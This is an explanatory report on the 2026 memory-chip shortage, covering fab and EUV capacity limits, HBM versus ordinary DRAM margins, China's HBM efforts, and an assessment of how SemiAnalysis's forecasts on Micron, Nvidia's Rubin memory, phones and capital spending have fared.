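Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that the first limit on supply was a lack of buildings. Memory makers stopped building factories, or fabs, after their losses in 2023. He said long AI conversations had made a shortage predictable by 2024, but prices took about a year to respond, and the makers waited another three to six months before starting to build. A fab takes two years to build, so he expected no meaningful new space until late 2027 or 2028.

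Clean rooms, which house the machines, are the scarce part. Patel said their air changes every three seconds. Fintool reported that Gary Dickerson, head of the equipment maker Applied Materials, also said clean-room space was limiting DRAM output in 2026. His company benefits from selling more machines, so his statement is stronger evidence than a memory maker's explanation of its own high prices. Masters (2026) likewise expected no material relief before 2028 in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a report for the research firm Gartner.

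Companies can expand sooner in some ways. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan, and any maker can move a line to a newer process, although yields are usually low at first. SiliconANGLE still put growth in DRAM wafer starts at only 6–8% a year at the end of 2026.

SK Hynix has since made much larger plans. In June 2026 it said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three Korean sites over the coming decades and bring the schedule for its Yongin complex forward by 12 years. It warned that even this expansion would not meet projected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

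### How many gigawatts could EUV machines support?

Patel expects EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. He said ASML could build about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030.

He measured AI computing capacity by the power its data centers draw. By his figures, one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes:

- 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, with about 20 EUV passes each
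- 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic
- 170,000 wafers of DRAM

The 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes, and Patel put the total at about 2 million. If the 5-nanometre wafers also take up to 20 passes each, about 0.8 to 0.9 million remain for DRAM, or roughly five per DRAM wafer. Memory would then account for about 40% of the total.

A machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 591,000 passes a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). Making one gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes 3.4 machines, which Patel rounded to 3.5. He estimated that 250 to 300 machines were already in use and that there would be 700 by the end of the decade, enough for about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, or 207 without rounding.

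The result is proportional to most of the inputs, so a 10% error in any one of those changes it by about 10%. Among these inputs, the most uncertain ones add the most uncertainty to the result.

| Assumption changed | Gigawatts per year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| AI chips get half of the machines' time | 103 |
| About 600 machines work through 2030, because the newest arrive too late | 177 |
| Each DRAM wafer needs one more EUV pass | 191 |
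| Machines process 100 wafers an hour | 276 |

The share of machine time that goes to AI is the most uncertain assumption. Patel assumed 100%, which he said was unrealistic because phones and PCs need advanced chips too. He also ignored improvements in machine speed "for simplicity's sake", although he said ASML was improving throughput rapidly. The first simplification raises his estimate and the second lowers it, so his 200 gigawatts is a rough guide to scale rather than a firm ceiling.

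DRAM wafers would probably run short before EUV machines did. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would take 34 million wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. Industry estimates cited by 卜 put Samsung's HBM production at about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. The AI industry would need about 11 times Samsung's 2027 figure. EUV is less essential for memory than for logic, since China's CXMT makes DRAM without it.

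The main obstacle to building more machines is that ASML relies on highly specialised suppliers, such as the German optics maker Zeiss, which cannot quickly train new staff and had not planned for so much demand. Money is a smaller obstacle. Patel put the cost of 3.5 machines at $1.2 billion, against about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data centers they support.

### When ordinary DRAM paid better

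In early 2026, HBM was no longer what Patel and colleagues had called it in 2024, "the most valuable and high-margin product the memory industry has ever had". If HBM uses three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, it must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the extra cost of packaging. The market research firm TrendForce put the premium for HBM3E at more than four times in the second quarter of 2025, but ordinary DRAM then became much more expensive.

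By the second quarter of 2026, HBM sold for nearly the same price per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM but cost about three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). At equal prices, an HBM wafer brings in only about a third as much as an ordinary DRAM wafer. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, confirmed in March that the company's margins were higher on its other memory than on HBM, according to TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026).

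In August, Tom's Hardware still put the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5, but this looks out of date. The same article reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter and 58–63% in the second, so they roughly tripled. If HBM prices had stayed the same, HBM would have gone from four times the price of ordinary DRAM to about 1.3 times.

The higher profits pulled some production towards ordinary memory. Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, cited Korean reports from June that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of its lines to HBM4. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, reported that both Korean companies were using their flexible capacity for DDR5 and other ordinary memory while delivering the HBM they had already promised, so contracts limited the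 shift.

It also looks temporary. Samsung expects the profit gap to narrow significantly in 2027, according to Digital Today, and its HBM wafers are forecast to rise by almost 40%. Memory makers are in a stronger position to negotiate HBM prices because they can move capacity to ordinary DRAM, such as DDR5, if buyers refuse to pay more, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*.

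Some buyers are looking for ways to use less HBM. 박 (2026) reported in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* that chip designers are considering stacks of 8 dies instead of 12. The same number of DRAM dies would then equip 50% more processors, and by the yield formula about 4% more of the dies would survive stacking. But each gigabyte would cost 10–20% more, because every stack would still need its own base die.

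### China's attempt to make its own

US export controls ban the sale of separate HBM stacks to China but allow some processors that contain HBM if their computing power is below a set limit. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues described how Chinese buyers got around the ban by importing packages containing HBM and removing the stacks for use elsewhere.

China is also building its own supply. Huawei works with XMC, which makes HBM wafers, and SJSemi, which packages them. Patel and colleagues said these companies had enough capacity for research but not for mass production. CXMT was further along and had stockpiled equipment in case the controls tightened. Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would mass-produce eight-high stacks of HBM2 in the first half of 2025, which had already ended when the essay appeared, and that its TSV capacity would match Micron's by the end of that year.

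The forecast for TSV capacity remains unconfirmed. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives no figures for CXMT's TSV capacity or HBM output. It ranks CXMT as the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker and names it as a Huawei supplier, but discusses it mainly as a source of ordinary memory that Apple would like permission to buy. CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military and is subject to US export restrictions.

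Even if CXMT matched Micron's TSV capacity, it might not supply as much usable AI memory. TSV capacity is measured in wafers, not working stacks, and HBM2 is several generations behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin.

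## SemiAnalysis's memory forecasts and how they have fared

On February 6, 2026, with memory prices already rising fast, Patel and colleagues wrote in *Memory Mania* that "we aren't even close to the peak". They expected this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones. They were right about the peak and probably about the size, but it is too early to tell how long the boom will last.

### Larger, and perhaps longer

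According to the essay, demand for memory historically jumped when a new kind of computing arrived, prices soared, and manufacturers built too much. Past booms usually peaked within one or two years.

| Boom | What raised demand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Windows PCs needed about four times as much memory | Companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995–96, and prices fell by more than 60% |
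| 2009–10 | Smartphones, and cloud servers with tens of gigabytes each | The contract price of a common DDR3 product fell 46% by November 2010 |
| 2017–18 | Cloud companies bought larger servers | Makers added capacity just as cloud companies slowed their buying |
| 2020–21 | Pandemic demand, with customers ordering two or three times what they needed | Memory makers were losing money by 2023 |

Patel and colleagues expected this boom to last longer than earlier ones for three reasons. Density was growing slowly, so increasing output depended on new buildings. The makers had also become cautious about expanding after their recent losses. And by the firm's count, only three or four sizable suppliers remain, down from about 20 in the mid-1990s, which leaves fewer companies to overbuild.

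Prices kept rising after February. TechInsights found that second-quarter prices beat earlier forecasts. The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Prices rose more slowly in the fourth quarter.

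Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* reported SemiAnalysis's paid forecast that DRAM prices would more than double in 2026 and rise by another double-digit percentage in 2027. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly tripled in the first half of 2026 alone, so the first part of the forecast was correct and, if anything, cautious.

The boom has also exceeded those of 2010 and 2017–18 on at least one measure. In *大摩点评英伟达“存储减半”传闻*, the Chinese financial reporter 卜 cites Morgan Stanley's calculation that DRAM sales in the three months to April were 298.5% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 2001. That comparison does not go back to 1993.

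It is not yet clear whether the boom will outlast the usual one or two years. Ordinary DRAM prices began to surge in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026), so by December 2026 the upswing was little more than a year old. It would have to continue past late 2027 to exceed two years.

### Did the firm call the shortage in 2024?

In *Memory Mania*, Dylan Patel and colleagues also wrote that SemiAnalysis had been "calling this out" since late 2024. He repeated the claim in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel and based it on the growth of KV caches.

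The public texts from 2024 support part of this. That September, Patel and colleagues wrote that AI's memory needs were "exploding" and estimated that HBM made up more than half the cost of manufacturing an H100 and more than 60% for its successor, Blackwell. But they treated memory mainly as an engineering problem and asked how DRAM makers could speed up innovation. No title in SemiAnalysis's public archive for late 2024 announces a shortage. The closest, from a Christmas post on Nvidia's GB300, mentions reasoning, inference, memory and the supply chain.

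The firm therefore saw early why demand would grow. If it also forecast a shortage and higher prices in 2024, it did so in research for paying clients.

### Micron's place in Rubin

The firm's most disputed forecast was about who would supply the HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin processors. According to the trade outlet SemiMedia's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm expected SK Hynix to provide about 70% in the first year, Samsung about 30%, and Micron nothing. Nvidia reportedly wanted each data wire to carry more than 11 billion bits a second, and Micron's samples fell short. Zuhair's *The Memory Industry Is at a Turning Point* linked the shortfall to Micron's base die, which the company designs itself and had been reluctant to move to an advanced process. Micron was reportedly redesigning the die for another round of Nvidia's tests in the second quarter.

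On February 11, Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, rejected "inaccurate reports" and said the company was already producing HBM4 in high volume and shipping it to customers, a quarter ahead of plan. He said the memory ran at more than 11 billion bits a second per wire. TrendForce News' *Micron Dismisses Sidelined Rumors, Confirms HBM4 Shipping a Quarter Early* (2026) also cites a Korean press report that Nvidia had tentatively given Micron about 20% of its orders in late 2025. In March, Micron announced volume production of a 36 GB stack designed for Rubin.

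Two days after Murphy spoke, TrendForce predicted that all three makers would qualify by the end of the second quarter and that Nvidia would use all of them because no single supplier could meet its needs. On June 5, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three had qualified.

TrendForce got both the outcome and the timing right. SemiAnalysis may have been right that Micron was late, but its forecast of a zero share was probably wrong, because Nvidia would have little reason to approve another supplier during a shortage and then buy nothing from it. Micron's first-year share could still be small, since qualification only makes a supplier eligible.

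Nvidia may also have accepted slower memory than SemiAnalysis expected. Each data wire in Rubin's HBM4 carries about 10 billion bits a second, below the reported requirement of 11 billion. Nvidia may want parts that can run faster than it plans to run them, but if it relaxed its requirement, Micron would have found it easier to qualify as a supplier.

Some of the criticism of this forecast relied on Micron's share price, which does not show how much HBM4 the company sold to Nvidia. 董's *黑色星期五”的导火索？* quotes an X user who compared SemiAnalysis's statements about Micron with the share price, which was $394.69 on February 6 and later passed $920. SemiAnalysis replied that its full report had called the HBM delay good for Micron, because ordinary DRAM had higher margins. The argument was sound, and Micron's chief executive confirmed the difference in margins the following month. But only subscribers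 could read that conclusion, while the zero-share forecast spread freely.

### Half the memory beside the central processor

On June 4, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would roughly halve the LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM similar to that in phones, in its Rubin racks. Each rack has 72 GPUs with their own HBM and 36 Vera central processors, which use LPDDR5X mounted on plug-in boards called SOCAMM modules. Each processor has eight modules, so switching from 192 GB to 96 GB modules cuts the rack's total from about 55 terabytes to 28 (36 × 8 × 96 GB). The HBM stays at 20.7 terabytes, according to TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026).

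The cut matters because Rubin systems can use this memory to hold KV caches that do not fit in HBM. A 100,000-token conversation with Qwen-2.5 72B needs a 33 GB cache, so the original configuration had room for nearly 1,700 such conversations and the smaller one for about 840.

Many investors took the news as a sign that AI companies needed less memory. A halved order usually means lower demand, and the modules were easy to confuse with HBM. Patel replied that nothing in the firm's analysis was bearish.

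The market research firm TrendForce also blamed short supply for the cut in *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026). It estimated that memory makers' early plans for 2027 would give Nvidia only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed. If that need assumes the original modules, the supply would equip about 60% of the processors Nvidia planned, or about 120% with modules half the size. TrendForce expected the smaller modules to let Nvidia sell more Vera processors, including in racks without GPUs.

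Morgan Stanley's analysts said they had confirmed that some racks would ship with less memory, and they agreed that supply was the reason. They estimated that a full halving would cut world DRAM demand by just over 2%. That seems to assume about 53,000 racks, the low end of their range for the next year. At the high end of 70,000 racks, the cut would be about 3%. Huang also rejected talk of falling demand and said there was no end to the shortage, according to TechNews' *打臉輝達記憶體需求砍半傳聞* (2026).

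Price probably mattered too. TrendForce News reports that the brokerage GF Securities estimates the smaller modules would cut the cost of LPDDR5X from $1.2 million a rack to $586,000. According to the same account, memory would have made up 29% of the rack's $2.1 million parts bill without the cut, while Nvidia prefers 20%. These figures are inconsistent, because $1.2 million is 57% of $2.1 million. The 29% is much closer to the share that $586,000 would represent.

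A shortage raises prices, and higher prices lead buyers to use less, so the two explanations are compatible. A better test of demand is whether Nvidia returns to larger modules when it can get them. Morgan Stanley expected that to happen soon after shipments began. But in August, Duprey (2026) reported in *Nvidia Is Cutting Rubin Ultra's Memory. Is Micron's HBM Boom in Danger?* that Nvidia was also testing smaller memory configurations for Rubin Ultra, its next flagship chip.

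### Did the report sink Micron's shares?

Micron's shares fell 7.7% on June 4 and 13% on June 5, closing at $864.01. Differing figures for the fall mostly come from mixing up the two days. Reuters' *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) confirms the 13% fall.

The main US index of chip stocks fell 10.3% on June 5, its worst day since March 2020. AMD lost almost 11% and Marvell 17%, though neither makes memory. 董 called the SemiAnalysis report the trigger, but Reuters did not mention it and pointed to disappointing results from the chip designer Broadcom and fears of higher interest rates after strong employment figures. In The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026), a Wells Fargo strategist blamed "positioning rather than fundamentals" and called chip stocks overbought.

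The SemiAnalysis report may have added to Micron's losses, but the stock fell only about three percentage points more than the chip index that day. It had risen more than 735% in the previous 12 months, which left it exposed to any wave of selling. On June 23, Micron fell another 13% after a slump in South Korean technology stocks, according to Morningstar's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff*. It soared two days later, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street drifts to a mixed finish after Micron soars* (2026).

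### Thirty percent of capital spending

SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would account for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. In the interview, the two Patels applied that figure to roughly $600 billion of spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, which would put memory spending at about $180 billion.

Higher prices could account for most of the increase in memory's share of spending from 8% to 30%. For the share to grow that much, spending on memory has to rise about 4.9-fold relative to spending on everything else. DRAM prices per bit rose about 4.5-fold in a year, by Counterpoint's figures. HBM prices rose much less, so companies probably bought more memory too, but not necessarily nearly four times as much per dollar of total spending.

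The estimate also looks high beside another from the same firm. Castellano, who writes a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that SemiAnalysis expected memory to exceed 30% of the cost of Nvidia's AI systems by the end of 2026 and 40% in 2027. But capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and deposits for later years, which contain almost no memory. If AI systems were 70% of capital spending and memory were 30% of their cost, that memory would make up only 21% of capital spending. The rest of the estimate would have to come from ordinary servers and storage. Patel added that Nvidia charges a margin on the memory in its products, so memory's share also depends on whether analysts count that margin as memory spending.

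### Phones and the rest of the market

The phone forecast was bolder. Patel said in March that annual smartphone sales had already fallen from 1.4 billion to about 1.1 billion and might drop to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. He said the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of cheap and mid-range phones, where memory is a larger part of the cost and margins are thin.

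Early figures pointed to a much smaller decline. TrendForce reported that smartphone production fell 1.7% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and expected a sharper fall in the second. If sales followed production and were spread evenly over the year, a 27% drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million would require sales in the remaining three quarters to be about 36% lower than the year before. A fall that steep is unlikely, so the forecast was probably far too pessimistic for 2026, even if its direction was right.

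Patel expected sales of expensive phones to hold up better. An iPhone has about 12 GB of DRAM, and he estimated that its cost had risen from about $50 to $150. He thought buyers would pay about $250 more, including the increase for storage chips and Apple's margin. He did not expect Apple to adjust much before the next iPhone. Apple did raise prices in June, according to the Associated Press, and its shares fell.

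Weak phone sales would help AI companies, because consumer devices use more than half of all memory. But halving phone sales would free less than half of the memory used in phones, since cheap models, which contain the least memory, disappear first.

### The case for a glut

The simplest reason to expect a glut is history, and much more capacity is coming. In September, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) projected that DRAM capacity would grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, and that the expansion would arrive more than six months earlier than the firm had expected. That is about 22% a year, roughly three times the growth in wafer starts in 2026.

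Some of today's demand may also be exaggerated. In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) argued that OpenAI and other AI companies appeared to be buying more memory than they needed, and that the threat of AI running on people's own devices might give them a reason to engineer a shortage. The motive is speculative, but stockpiling would fit what happened in 2020–21, when memory makers could not tell real demand from panic orders. Morgan Stanley's analysts disagreed. They took Nvidia's smaller modules as evidence of a real shortage, since a company with spare stock would not need to ship racks with less memory.

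Long-term contracts may delay a fall in prices. Counterpoint's analysts thought they made even a gradual decline unlikely for at least 18 months, until about March 2028. Nvidia signed one with SK Hynix in June. In November, TechInsights reported in a headline that SK Hynix had sold out its HBM through 2029. Morgan Stanley regarded such contracts as a symptom of the shortage rather than its cause. The contracts also commit customers to estimates of their needs years ahead, which could be too high.

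Other forecasts also put the risk in 2028 or later. According to TIKR's *Micron Technology Stock Slides 5%*, Goldman Sachs expected supply to stay tight through at least 2027, and Cantor Fitzgerald thought it could stay tight until the end of 2028. SK Hynix has warned that even its enlarged building program will not meet demand. If significant new fabs open in late 2027 or 2028, as Patel expected, they would add a large amount of supply at about the time Counterpoint's 18 months end.

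### Who benefits from these forecasts

SemiAnalysis has extended the DRAM forecasts in its paid Memory Model from 2027 to 2030. A dramatic free introduction helps sell the paid forecasts, and a long shortage makes them more valuable to clients.

SemiAnalysis has rules to limit conflicts of interest. According to its *Compliance Policies*, it follows the research standards of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, but is not a FINRA member. Staff need approval for every trade and face restrictions on trading hundreds of chip and AI securities. A qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before publication, but does not review the newsletter. These rules address staff trading on their own research, but not the question from a critic quoted by 董, who asked whether wealthy clients were getting accurate information while ordinary subscribers were left confused.

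Memory makers have a stronger interest in predictions of shortage, which help them raise prices and persuade customers to sign long contracts. Nvidia has mixed interests because it pays for the memory but also wants investors to believe that demand for AI hardware is strong. Morgan Stanley recommended Micron's shares while arguing that Nvidia's cut was no reason to worry about demand.
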